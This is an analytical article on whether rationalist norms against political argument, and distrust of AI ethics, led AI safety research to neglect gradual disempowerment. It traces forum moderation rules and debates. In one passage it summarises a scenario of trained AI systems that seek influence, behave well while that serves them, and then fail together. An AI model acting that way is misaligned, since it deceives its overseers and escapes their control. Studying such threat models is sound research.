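# Rationalist avoidance of politics, distrust of AI ethics, and the neglect of slow AI failure

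## What the claim says and whom it concerns

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims mainly to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Before 2025, most writing in the field dealt with one kind of catastrophe, in which a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) suddenly takes power. Much less dealt with the possibility that people gradually lose control as AI does more and more of the work in markets and governments that continue to function. One explanation for the imbalance is the culture of the rationalist community, an intellectual movement that began on a few blogs and in which the field grew up. On this account, the community discouraged political argument and distrusted scholars of AI ethics, so it lacked the ideas it needed to study the slower danger.

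### The communities

The rationalist community grew around Overcoming Bias, a blog that started in 2006, and LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members study cognitive biases and probability to reason better, and many of them worry about AI that surpasses human intelligence. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement whose adherents try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The rationalist community has no clear border, and a researcher may read LessWrong every day without accepting its customs, which makes claims about what "the culture" did to the field harder to test.

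The ties to AI safety are nonetheless close. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings with their decision to enter the field. Academic centres came later, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened at Berkeley in 2016. Much of the field's money comes from donors with links to effective altruism. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Some researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

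*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the result as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It traces how forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together. Members now work across companies, universities and policy organisations, so a custom that took hold on a blog in the 2000s could have spread to these institutions, or could have faded.

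AI ethics here means scholarship on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, date from 2018. Much of this work is sociotechnical, meaning that it treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that AI safety should also take this approach, and called the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate.

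*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers focused on injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers on anticipated risks from AI capabilities, though concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the study drew its safety papers from an earlier dataset, 35 organisations and some individual researchers. It left out blog posts, which seldom carry usable metadata. That was reasonable for the study's purpose, but it excludes LessWrong, where any effect of rationalist customs ought to be strongest.

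The claim about neglect concerns AI safety as safety researchers and organisations understand it, a narrower field centred on catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and argues that this view is in tension with how those researchers and organisations talk about their field. On the simple view, much of AI ethics is AI safety, and the supposed neglect shrinks because people inside the field were studying institutions all along.

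### Slow structural failure

Slow structural failure is a loss of human welfare or control that happens through markets, institutions and incentives, without a sudden takeover by one AI. An early and widely read account came from inside the community, in *What failure looks like*, which the safety researcher Paul Christiano posted on LessWrong in March 2019. Christiano thought the usual picture of a malicious system that surprises its creators was probably wrong, and described two other ways things could go badly.

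In the first story, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, and these displace the goals they cannot measure. Police forces reduce reported crime, eventually by hiding information and suppressing complaints. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, and people really are getting richer in the meantime. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that serves them, and then many fail together during some crisis. Only the first story is slow throughout. Christiano did not claim that either was original.

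The name "gradual disempowerment" dates from January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out a longer argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Christiano's slow failure starts from bad measures of what people want, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when institutions no longer need people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures now mostly deliver outcomes people can live with, for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whatever anyone intends. The paper suggests that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

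In the American economy, for example, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People largely produce for other people, and they can buy because they can work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to more complex ones. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave them without other work to move to. Wages would shrink, and households would lose the purchasing power through which they decide what the economy makes. This could happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision falls behind a firm that delegates decisions to AI. Once workers and employers expect a skill to lose its value, they stop investing in it, so AI replaces the workers sooner.

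Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday compliance. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence pushed states towards wider rights and more responsive institutions. Their main comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to heed their citizens. If most tax revenue came from the profits of AI, other countries would end up in the same position. Security forces matter as much as revenue, because human soldiers can refuse orders and a government has to be wary of harming the population from which it recruits them. Automated forces with better surveillance would weaken both restraints, and might end the possibility of revolt as a last resort.

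The argument about culture is similar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass on to one another would not face that limit.

One objection is that the three systems can correct each other, since the state regulates the market and public opinion restrains the state. The paper's answer is that power in one system can also be used to influence the others, as in the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. Suppose automation leaves most citizens without wages, and the government taxes AI profits to pay them an income. This eases the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it for income and have lost much of their influence over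 it.

The process could stop at what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks. It could also go on to absolute disempowerment, in which AI-driven activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked, so aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. The paper therefore calls for help from economics, political science, sociology and institutional theory, among other fields.

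This argument rests on incentives and historical comparison. Rentier states are the closest real case, but they still need human soldiers and officials, so they cannot show what happens when a state needs none. The claim about culture can hold even if this argument is wrong. It requires only that safety researchers could have made and examined this sort of argument earlier, and seldom did.

Some rationalists did make the argument about slow AI failure. Kulveit and colleagues list several predecessors, including Christiano, a 2016 essay on automated corporations from the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, and work by Robin Hanson, the economist behind Overcoming Bias. So the claim can only be that such work was scarce. Kulveit and colleagues judge that two scenarios, deliberate misuse and abrupt action by misaligned systems, have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. This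 is an informed judgement rather than a count, and they have a rival scenario to present.

### Four routes from culture to neglect

The cultural explanation runs together four mechanisms, each of which could operate without the others.

**Avoidance.** Individual researchers may have learned to avoid questions about power. The rationalist community discourages political argument, especially partisan argument (the politics norm), and the best-known text on this norm is Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer". In his 2021 post *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, the safety researcher Andrew Critch named "a collective aversion to politics" as one possible cause of a blind spot, and he labelled this as observation and speculation. Researchers saying they dropped such a question because it felt political would be good evidence for this explanation, as would discussions in which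 somebody invoked the norm to cut short an analysis of institutions. Evidence that people invoked the norm only against campaigning and party quarrels would count against it. A reply to Critch's post makes roughly this point, saying that members mostly use the slogan to discourage doing politics, not thinking about it.

A few days after the disempowerment paper came out, Jan Kulveit described in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* the recurring ways people avoid its argument. He called the account subjective, though his co-authors had sometimes noticed similar patterns. It is decent evidence that people avoid the subject but much weaker evidence of why, since they might equally do so because nobody has a workable plan for the problem.

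A forum can reduce discussion of a subject by making posts about it less visible, even if nobody's views change. LessWrong divides posts into frontpage posts, which appear on the homepage by default, and personal blog posts, which do not. If moderators classify political posts as personal, fewer people read and answer them, and writers who want readers choose other topics. Written rules and moderation decisions could establish this, particularly if essays on AI and institutions lost visibility where comparable technical essays kept it. Prominent essays on slow failure would weaken the case, and Christiano's post is one, with the forum's "curated" mark and a score of 437. But the post is very abstract. It describes corporations capturing regulators and police deceiving citizens without naming a party or politician. A rule that restricts the visibility of partisan writing might not affect that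 kind of political economy (the study of how power, ownership and institutions shape markets, and how markets shape them), but might still discourage people from applying it to a particular government or company.

Rationalist culture may have shaped the field mainly through who joined. Ahmed and colleagues sketch a typical path: a computer science student with ethical worries joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI), finds the forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers in the evenings. If students who dislike politics feel at home along that path, and political science students visit once and leave, the field will have few people equipped to study states and markets, even if it never silences anyone. To test this, researchers would need to know what newcomers cared about before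 they arrived and what became of those who left. They would also need to compare newcomers with computer science students in general. If those students show as little interest in politics, the rationalist community did not need to filter out people who cared about it.

Scholars of AI ethics may already have had useful ideas about how institutions and technology shape each other, and safety researchers may have failed to take them up because they distrusted the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two fields merely coexist, one may rediscover the other's concepts without citing them. Citation and co-authorship data can show how separate the fields are, and public statements can show whether distrust was the reason. This explanation also requires that AI ethics had ideas that applied to slow loss of control.

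Missing citations are weak evidence of distrust. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing make the same complaint about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, who "reinvent" existing methods, even though politics doesn't divide the two groups. Academics also kept their distance from AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal and a co-author of the disempowerment paper, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off research on alignment and existential risk as "very fringe".

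### Cause and mistake

The question here is whether the culture reduced work on slow structural failure, not whether that reduction was a mistake. Someone could accept that the politics norm diverted effort and still approve of it, because they think sudden takeover was the more urgent danger or that partisan quarrels would have wrecked a small field. Someone else could think the neglect was a disaster but not blame the culture, because they believe funders, technical training or the state of AI at the time would have produced it anyway. Answering the causal question means comparing what safety researchers wrote with what they would have written under different customs, which nobody can observe. All four routes and several rival explanations would account for the same shortage, so the shortage alone is not enough to choose between them. The evidence has to come from the steps between the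 culture and the shortage. The best documented of these is the politics norm, which members wrote down and moderators applied.

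## The rule against political argument and how forums applied it

### What the essay advised

The politics norm began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), a short essay on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that people reason badly about politics because of how humans evolved. When humans were evolving, politics affected who had wealth, allies and sex, and taking the wrong side in an argument could get a person killed. He thought people arguing about the minimum wage today react as if the stakes were still that high. He cited no evidence for this and called the reasons obvious. His advice does not depend on the evolutionary explanation, though. It requires only that people reason worse about politics than about most other things.

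He also compared political debate to war. "Arguments are soldiers", he wrote, meaning that people who have picked a side feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, and that conceding a point feels like betrayal. Someone who weighs evidence fairly at work as a scientist may stop doing so once a question has a "Blue or Green position". Blue and Green were his names for two opposed factions, and members of the community still use them.

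The advice was fairly narrow. A writer making a point about science or reasoning should avoid examples from current politics, and a writer whose point is about politics should pick an old case, such as Louis XVI. Yudkowsky's example of what to avoid was a standard puzzle from AI research on nonmonotonic reasoning, a branch of logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion: all Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist? Yudkowsky complained that the puzzle distracts students and might make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses, or even keep them out of the field. He wanted fewer political remarks so that people of any party would feel able to stay. According to the cultural explanation, the custom that grew out of his essay led AI safety to lose a different group of recruits, the people who wanted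 to study politics.

Yudkowsky denied that he wanted the site to be apolitical. He wrote that anyone with a real reason to discuss attempts to ban evolution from schools should do so, as long as they did not blame the whole Republican Party. But parts of the essay support a stricter reading. He called politics "a terrible domain in which to learn rationality, or discuss rationality" unless everyone taking part is already rational, and no forum meets that condition. He also wrote that the community is better off if writers leave out the accusation against the Republican Party, whether or not the party really is at fault. He was therefore asking people to withhold claims about which faction is to blame, even though some of those claims might be true. An account of slow structural failure can mostly do without such claims, because it attributes the failure to incentives that act on everyone.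 They are harder to avoid when the author wants to explain which government or company is making things worse.

### How the advice became a custom

Five years later, a user called thomblake thought the advice had become stricter through an "unintentional creep from the original intent". In *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* (2012), he quoted Yudkowsky's denial and argued that people should be able to write posts mainly about politics, if they tied them to rationality, without being downvoted for the subject alone. He would have kept politics off-topic under most posts and given visitors who came only to campaign a separate thread. He also acknowledged that the drift might be limited to a few people, including himself.

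Several people who replied to thomblake defended the politics taboo. One called it one of the best things about the site. Another was grateful not to know the politics of most of the posters they recognised. A third predicted that a politics thread would damage other discussions, because readers would learn who was Blue and who was Green and then vote accordingly on every other subject.

One of the defenders agreed with thomblake about what Yudkowsky had meant but still preferred the stricter custom. This commenter described it as a scale of rising penalties, with more leeway for respected members, and said the community could discuss politics if it really needed to. The commenter's first example of such a need was a bill in the US Congress to regulate research on "FAI", or friendly AI, the community's early term for AI that would be good for people. So at least one supporter of the taboo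 assumed that AI legislation would be an exception.

Another commenter made a complaint more directly relevant to the neglect of institutions. They wanted a thread on political theory and had no interest in debating the president's latest speech. But a vocal part of the site, they wrote, also treated democracy versus authoritarianism, feminism and the purpose of juries as off limits, which made some real-world problems very hard to discuss. If that was common, the norm discouraged the kind of thinking that a theory of slow failure needs, as well as party quarrels. However, this is one person's account of how other members reacted when LessWrong was three years old, and the site had no written rule against discussing juries.

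By January 2021, thomblake's complaint had become a fairly common account of the site's history. *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021) reduces Yudkowsky's essay to four claims: politics damages people's thinking; points about other things don't need political examples; points about politics in general should use old examples; and a post on a current dispute should not condemn a whole party unless that is the point. Many readers remembered only the first claim, which was also the title, and passed it on to their friends. Some heard it as "politics == boo", and LessWrong ended up with "a vague norm about avoiding politics at all". The post takes no position on whether that was bad. It reprints the essay under a new title to help people remember the advice about examples as well.

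A commenter there suggested that the slogan also succeeded because it was polite. Members could tell a newcomer who argued badly about politics that politics kills minds in general, rather than that the newcomer wasn't ready for it. If this is right, the phrase spread partly as a convenient way to turn people away, and members could have used it constantly without holding any view on whether institutions deserve study.

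The phrase stayed in use. Many later posts link to *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, and Andrew Critch counted them when he wrote about the community's blind spots. In one from June 2022, the author asked whether anyone could post about abortion policy "without getting super downvoted". Ordinary members enforced the norm with their votes, whatever the moderators did.

### How moderators decide what readers see

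Members who remember the older LessWrong disagree about whether it ever banned election talk or people just followed an unwritten custom. Written rules came with the site's relaunch in 2017. The frontpage guidelines from September of that year include "hot-button political issues" among the things to keep to a minimum, but not on the list of things that are off limits, which covers threats, harassment and spam. The moderators explained that hot-button issues spread quickly and crowd out everything else, stir up emotions that make agreement harder, and usually come up because of a news item that will not matter in a few years. They declined to define the term and asked members not to spend time arguing about its definition.

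The same guidelines discouraged subjects of passing interest, such as a politician's recent actions, and subjects the public already discussed widely. They described the best topics as "consequential and neglected". An essay on how AI might gradually take influence away from workers and voters would have done well by these standards in 2017, because few people were writing about the subject and the essay would still be worth reading ten years later.

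According to LessWrong's FAQ, people may post on almost any topic, and moderators decide which posts get frontpage status. A frontpage post has to be relevant to the site's main interests, timeless (not about recent events), and an attempt to explain rather than persuade. Everything else stays on the author's personal blog, including "divisive topics (which we generally keep off the frontpage)". Readers can still find personal posts through the author's profile, through the page that lists all posts, or by ticking a box on the homepage. Recent comments on them also appear in a discussion feed lower on the homepage, but moderators sometimes hide those comments from the feed when they think a discussion is becoming especially controversial, political or unproductive. They don't object to such discussions but don't want them to be the first thing newcomers see.

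A personal post can lose many readers because only frontpage posts can be "curated". Moderators curate about three posts each week and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Over half of the subscribers usually open the email.

During the pandemic, the rule hid useful writing from people who wanted it, and moderators later made an exception for a subject they thought urgent and a writer they trusted. In May 2020 they stopped putting most posts about COVID-19 on the frontpage, including the weekly updates by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In the comments on *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, moderators recalled readers complaining that they had not known about the updates and wished they had seen them. One commenter was surprised to learn that the homepage had a button for showing personal posts. From December the moderators put Mowshowitz's updates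 back on the frontpage, although he had called for the end of the World Health Organization and described the mayor of New York as the "second-worst person". They agreed that this broke their own guidelines but said readers needed good information.

In August 2021, a moderator writing as Raemon asked people who wanted to discuss politics on LessWrong to read thirteen posts first, ten of them by Yudkowsky, and to be extra careful and charitable (Raemon 2021, *LessWrong Political Prerequisites*). He added that moderators do not promote news-driven posts to the frontpage, so only longtime readers are likely to see them, and he suggested that anyone who had joined to weigh in on a current dispute start with other subjects. The thirteen posts cover bias, argument and hostility between groups, but not how governments or markets work, so they would teach a member to argue about politics more fairly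 without teaching them more about politics itself.

It takes some work to establish which of these rules still apply. LessWrong's guide for new users contains no separate rule on politics and describes the FAQ as "getting a bit out of date". LessWrong's management discouraged posts about American politics for many years but stopped in the early 2020s, when politics had become more relevant to members' goals. It still keeps such posts off the frontpage unless the author tries hard to be timeless and non-partisan, but in practice members can write what they like about politics on a personal blog.

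Moderators review every newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. They hold newcomers who write about AI to particularly high standards, and by Raemon's account they are also stricter with people who arrive wanting to talk about politics. A political scientist whose first post was about AI and the state could face both kinds of scrutiny. That might have affected who joined, though nobody has published figures on it.

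### The EA Forum's policy

The EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, has its own, more specific policy, which its moderators wrote during an American presidential campaign. They promised not to ban any content for being political, but they keep two kinds of post in the personal blog category. The first is advocacy for or against a candidate, including posts that neutrally ask for opinions about one, since the answers will mostly be advocacy. The second is discussion of policies with only a "tenuous connection" to the main causes of effective altruism. The frontpage can include posts on a general method for scoring any candidate and posts on policies directly connected to a core cause, such as a campaign to increase Canadian development aid. As on LessWrong, the main list on the homepage leaves out personal blog posts unless a reader changes the settings.

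The phrase "tenuous connection" could cause trouble for structural arguments. One commenter on the policy gave the example of people who believe that animal exploitation is inseparable from capitalism. They might propose changing economic policy to help animals, and a moderator could easily judge the link too indirect. Someone who argued in 2020 that labour law or media ownership would determine how much influence people keep once AI is widespread might have had the same difficulty. However, the commenter was describing a hypothetical problem and named no post that moderators had treated this way.

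*politics and the ea forum* (2024) describes how a moderator treated an earlier post by the same author. That post compared the two presidential candidates on five subjects that effective altruists care about (AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people abroad) and ended by urging American readers to vote for one of them. It had 23 points after about an hour. A moderator then moved it to the personal blog category, and the author saw attention fall away. The author admitted that the post was partisan but thought a community devoted to careful reasoning should be able to handle it. Some commenters agreed, and pointed out that bitter posts about scandals inside the movement had stayed on the frontpage. Others defended the decision, partly because the movement would have to work with whoever won. Although the post discussed AI, the endorsement is enough to explain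 the moderator's decision, because the written policy names endorsements.

### Two disputed threads on LessWrong

LessWrong's rules are vaguer, and its moderators have disagreed about what they mean. In one thread a member asked why normally profit-seeking companies, such as Disney and the Hollywood studios, were "leaning so hard woke", using the mostly pejorative word for progressive positions on race, gender and sexuality. Many of the answers treated this as the question about incentives that it was. Some people thought court rulings on discrimination had led cautious companies to adopt ever more visible training programmes. Others pointed to pressure from employees, spending by devoted fans, or the free publicity that controversy brings. One person suggested that companies liked this sort of activism because it distracted people from activism that would cost the companies more.

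One moderator put the question on the frontpage, and Raemon moved it back to the personal blog. He explained that the team was divided. The published rule excluded highly divisive topics from the frontpage, and the site's tooltip still included an instruction to avoid political ones. His colleagues Oliver Habryka and Ruby Bloom wanted to judge posts only by whether they were timeless. Raemon, who was in the minority, saw the appeal but thought that in practice the rule against politics was too important to lose. The post would probably have stayed off the frontpage under his colleagues' standard too, because Habryka did not find it very timeless.

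The choice between these tests matters for writing about slow structural failure. An essay on how companies capture the agencies that regulate them is timeless, so it belongs on the frontpage under the rule that Habryka and Bloom preferred, but a moderator applying a rule against politics could reasonably keep it off. Raemon told the member that to pass the timelessness test, an author should explain why the question will still matter in a decade, when the media have moved on, and that to pass the politics test, the author should try to draw readers' attention away from the conflict. Most writing about AI and institutions before 2025 was abstract enough to pass both tests. The question about Disney passed neither, although it was a reasonable question about how markets respond to culture.

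Raemon and Elizabeth wrote the second thread, *What's a good methodology for "is Trump unusual about executive overreach / institution erosion / corruption?"*, in January 2026. Raemon had supported the taboo in the 2012 discussion with thomblake, and he now described himself and most of his rationalist colleagues as "mostly being pretty a-political" for fifteen years. The two asked how to find out whether Donald Trump was eroding American institutions more than earlier presidents had. They planned to use about 250 AI agents, one for each year of American history, to search for incidents such as a president ignoring a court order. Other possible measures included pardons, executive orders, troop deployments without the approval of Congress, and how much richer each president became in office. They wanted critics to propose better measures before they ran the search.

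Some commenters objected to the method, saying that the chosen measures were bound to make Trump look bad, that language models lean left, and that newspapers report scandals more thoroughly in some periods than in others. After thinking about it overnight, Raemon conceded that his framing would not work for engaging committed Trump supporters.

Other people objected to the thread's existence. One said the site was "a marvelously politics-free space" and should stay that way. They withdrew part of this as an over-reaction after someone argued that rationalists have most to offer where it is hardest to be rational. Another said that an author who admits to breaking a rule has still broken it. Raemon replied that Yudkowsky had only advised against unnecessary political examples, and that members had discussed COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and Trump's first term when these seemed important.

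His account of why the thread had seemed to come from nowhere is more useful for judging the cultural explanation. He wrote that members had been discussing Trump for some time, but in person and on private Slack channels, because they mostly did not talk about politics on LessWrong. When they finally raised the subject there, they assumed much that other readers had never seen argued. He compared this with an earlier period when the site was in decline and much of the discussion about AI safety, including what Open Philanthropy would be willing to fund, also happened in private.

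If Raemon is right, it's risky to infer what people in AI safety thought about from what they posted. Some of them may have discussed power and institutions at length in private. But outsiders can't correct private talk or build on it as they can with published work, and Raemon thought the private circles had more extreme filter bubbles than the forum. A norm that made these discussions private could therefore have held back research on institutions even if it changed nobody's interests.

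### What the rules demoted

Moderators on both forums made endorsements and news commentary less visible, and LessWrong's moderators did the same to at least one question about corporate incentives that used language from a current dispute. The written rules did not restrict general theory about institutions, or discussion of AI governance, as long as the author did not tell people how to vote. Christiano's post on slow failure must have been on the frontpage, since LessWrong's moderators curated it.

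More recently, members have also upvoted posts that come closer to party politics. "Making a conservative case for alignment" scored 208 points on LessWrong in November 2024, and "What Washington Says About AGI" scored 135 in January 2026. These scores suggest that writing about AI gave an author some protection from the taboo, as its defender had assumed in 2012. But they don't show where moderators placed the posts, and both posts came too late to explain much about the years before 2025.

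There are no known examples of moderators on either forum demoting an essay on the political economy of AI, though a systematic comparison with technical essays might find some. The closest case is the EA Forum's comparison of presidential candidates. The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that moderators hid general essays on the subject. It is more plausible that they hid work applying the theory to a particular government or company, where a moderator who judged whether a post was political could easily have disagreed with one who judged whether it was timeless.

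The unwritten custom is harder to assess than the rules. It was broader, at least in the experience of the commenter who found juries and democracy off limits, and members enforced it with downvotes they didn't have to justify. Someone who expected those downvotes could decide not to write, and a forum's records would not show that decision.

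## Reasons for keeping AI safety out of politics, and the replies

Members who downvoted political posts often had good reasons. The cultural explanation depends on whether the best arguments for restraint ruled out only campaigning for candidates or also studying how states and markets work. If they ruled out both, a community that believed them would have neglected slow structural failure more or less on purpose. If they ruled out only campaigning, members who also avoided studying institutions went further than their own arguments justified.

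### Worse arguments and partisan newcomers

Yudkowsky blamed human instinct for the poor quality of political debate. In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (2025), Raemon blamed incentives. He wanted a political bloc strong enough to help stop dangerous AI, but he worried about how belonging to one would affect people's judgement. Much of the world, he wrote, runs on unspoken alliances whose members praise each other and keep quiet about each other's faults. Anyone who wants to know whether a politician keeps promises has to ask people who have worked with that politician, and they often belong to such an alliance or fear retaliation. Supporters who collect votes and money then press others, including people who never joined, not to ask awkward questions.

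This can happen even to people who stay calm. A researcher who depends on the goodwill of a senator or an AI company has a reason not to publish unflattering findings about them. That is a good reason for people who study institutions to stay out of coalitions, but not to stop studying institutions. Raemon also recommended comments by John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, who thought that asking whom to blame always starts a fight over status. Wentworth preferred to ask what incentives people create by blaming someone. He was happy for people to model such fights as long as they didn't join in while doing it, which is close to Christiano's distinction between analysing conflict and taking sides.

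The LessWrong post *Political topics attract participants inclined to use the norms of mainstream political debate* (2015) makes a separate argument, that political threads will draw in many outsiders who can't discuss politics sensibly, even if every current member can. A site can absorb a few newcomers with different habits, but not a large number. The author therefore doubted that LessWrong could have only slightly more politics. Either it would turn up in every thread, or members would keep it to a minimum.

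One reader asked for evidence beyond intuition, and another hadn't noticed any influx of people who only wanted to argue about politics. The author agreed that it wasn't happening on LessWrong. The closest thing to an example was the comment section of Slate Star Codex, which one reader thought was heading that way. The lack of an influx doesn't refute the argument either, because the argument was a forecast and LessWrong had been limiting political discussion for years.

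The author didn't mean to exclude political theory, and said that LessWrong had always had "tons of meta-political content" without trouble. A commenter agreed that members mostly debated political philosophy, not whether Ted Cruz was the greatest man alive. But another commenter, who wrote about thinkers such as John Rawls, said readers reacted badly because they feared his posts would start partisan fights, although he had never seen one do so. The commenter who found juries and democracy off limits in 2012 reported a similar experience. These are only two complaints, but both describe members applying the argument against discussing politics to theory, which its defenders had exempted.

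Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether the difficulty of discussing politics is a good enough reason to avoid it. One compared avoiding politics to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp, and said people should debate what needs debating. Another replied that a subject can need debate without LessWrong being the right place for it, and doubted that arguments there would improve politics anywhere else. That reply is sensible for presidential elections, which millions of people already discuss, but weaker for the question of what advanced AI would do to governments, which few people elsewhere took seriously in 2015.

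### Capture by outside factions

A LessWrong moderator once explained the frontpage rule as a way to stop mainstream political forces from co-opting the site. The same moderator thought AI safety organisations could distort discussion too, and wanted to keep news about them off the frontpage because comments from staff at prominent groups seemed to gain support just from who had written them.

A reader of Raemon's post on coalitions thought that formally bipartisan movements tend to break apart once they matter, because members disagree about which party is the more acceptable ally. The reader's example was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. According to the reader, the donor David Gelbaum gave the club $200 million along with an ultimatum about immigration, the club split, and the winning side turned it into a left-leaning activist organisation. The reader acknowledged that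 the alliance may also have let the club do things it could not have done alone.

Raemon responded by proposing safeguards for the bloc. He had felt uneasy donating to Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in 2022, because the main argument for Flynn was that he was an effective altruist. He felt more confident giving $7,000 to Alex Bores in 2025, because Bores, a New York legislator, had already got an AI safety bill through the state legislature. Raemon wanted independent evaluators to check candidates' records privately while fundraising was still quiet, and to publish their assessments afterwards. The evaluators would not rally donors themselves, and they would not share an employer, since colleagues feel pressure to protect each other's reputations. When a commenter asked who would check the evaluators, he said that readers of the published reports would. The system was still a proposal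 that he hoped others would help build, so there is no record yet of whether it works.

Outsiders may see the AI safety community as a faction trying to take over. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to increase its power, whatever its members' motives, by doing things like raising money, placing people in governments and companies, and favouring applicants who share its worries. Other people notice and resist, and Ngo's examples of resistance included AI ethics scholars asking whose values AI would follow. He suggested that the community do more to inform the public and to create mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. That work requires a theory of institutions, so anyone who took his warning seriously would have had more reason to study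 political economy.

### One party's cause

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026), a LessWrong essay, opens with an imaginary astronomer who finds an asteroid with an even chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. People would start to wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The author thinks leading figures in AI safety make the same mistake when they comment on housing, foreign wars or campus culture.

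The author thinks leaving politics entirely would be stupid for a movement that wants governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties. The essay calls this kind of politics "load-bearing" because the movement can't reach its goals without it. It calls all other politics "hobby politics" and argues that every hobby opinion makes the whole movement somewhat less credible to people who disagree with that opinion.

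Climate change serves as a warning because it split people along party lines even though protecting the planet for our children was about as universal a message as campaigners could find. The author blames fossil fuel companies, which spent decades presenting climate action as a left-wing cause, and activists who seemed to confirm this by taking up many other causes. To keep AI safety from becoming partisan too, safety organisations should endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI safety itself. People in public-facing roles should keep their opinions on other issues to themselves, and the movement should cultivate supporters on the left and the right.

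One commenter thought this history too simple and pointed out that almost half of the people considering a vote for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour action on climate change. A reviewer of Ngo's 2024 post made a more damaging objection, though it was not aimed at this essay. The reviewer argued that in the United States any issue that becomes prominent enough also becomes partisan, and that AI safety advocates can do little about this without electoral reform. If so, restraint about hobby politics would achieve less than the essay claims.

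Unlike the arguments about newcomers and capture, this one is easily extended from campaigning to research. One of the author's central aims is to prevent the full disempowerment of humanity, so work on how it might happen ought to count as load-bearing. But all the author's examples of load-bearing politics concern control over AI development. A reader persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues would want to add the taxation of AI profits, the bargaining power of workers and the control of automated armies. To someone who expects a sudden takeover, most of these look like left-wing side issues. The rule is to stick to the main danger, so people who disagree about what that is will draw the line in different places.

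A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued that the damage had already happened. Safety-minded people were "allergic to the left", the commenter wrote, and so lacked its suspicion of commercial motives. Many of them read about AI risk on LessWrong, went to work on alignment at for-profit laboratories, and ended up helping companies race each other. The commenter thought that with a left-wing "immune system" they would have worked against AI from outside.

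The author answered that most people at the laboratories were "mostly apolitical tech nerds", and that the left made a poor ally because much of it thinks AI doesn't work. Neither of them offered data on who joined the companies or why. The author conceded more than they seem to have intended, since the complaint was that people without political instincts had joined. Someone else in the discussion thought AI would most likely kill everyone by way of a dictatorship, and that the movement worried far too little about who would control aligned systems. One could accept this argument for paying attention to power without joining the left.

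### The case for more politics

The most direct complaint about missing research is *Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025), an EA Forum post by LintzA, who argued that public silence about politics makes people underrate it. Effective altruists often defer to senior figures, so when those figures don't mention politics, newcomers conclude that it must matter less than it seems. LintzA also thought that most organisations did essentially no political analysis, and that the few that did would never publish it. As a result, most people in the movement had not foreseen the Trump administration's DOGE cuts, which LintzA called probably the decade's biggest event in global health.

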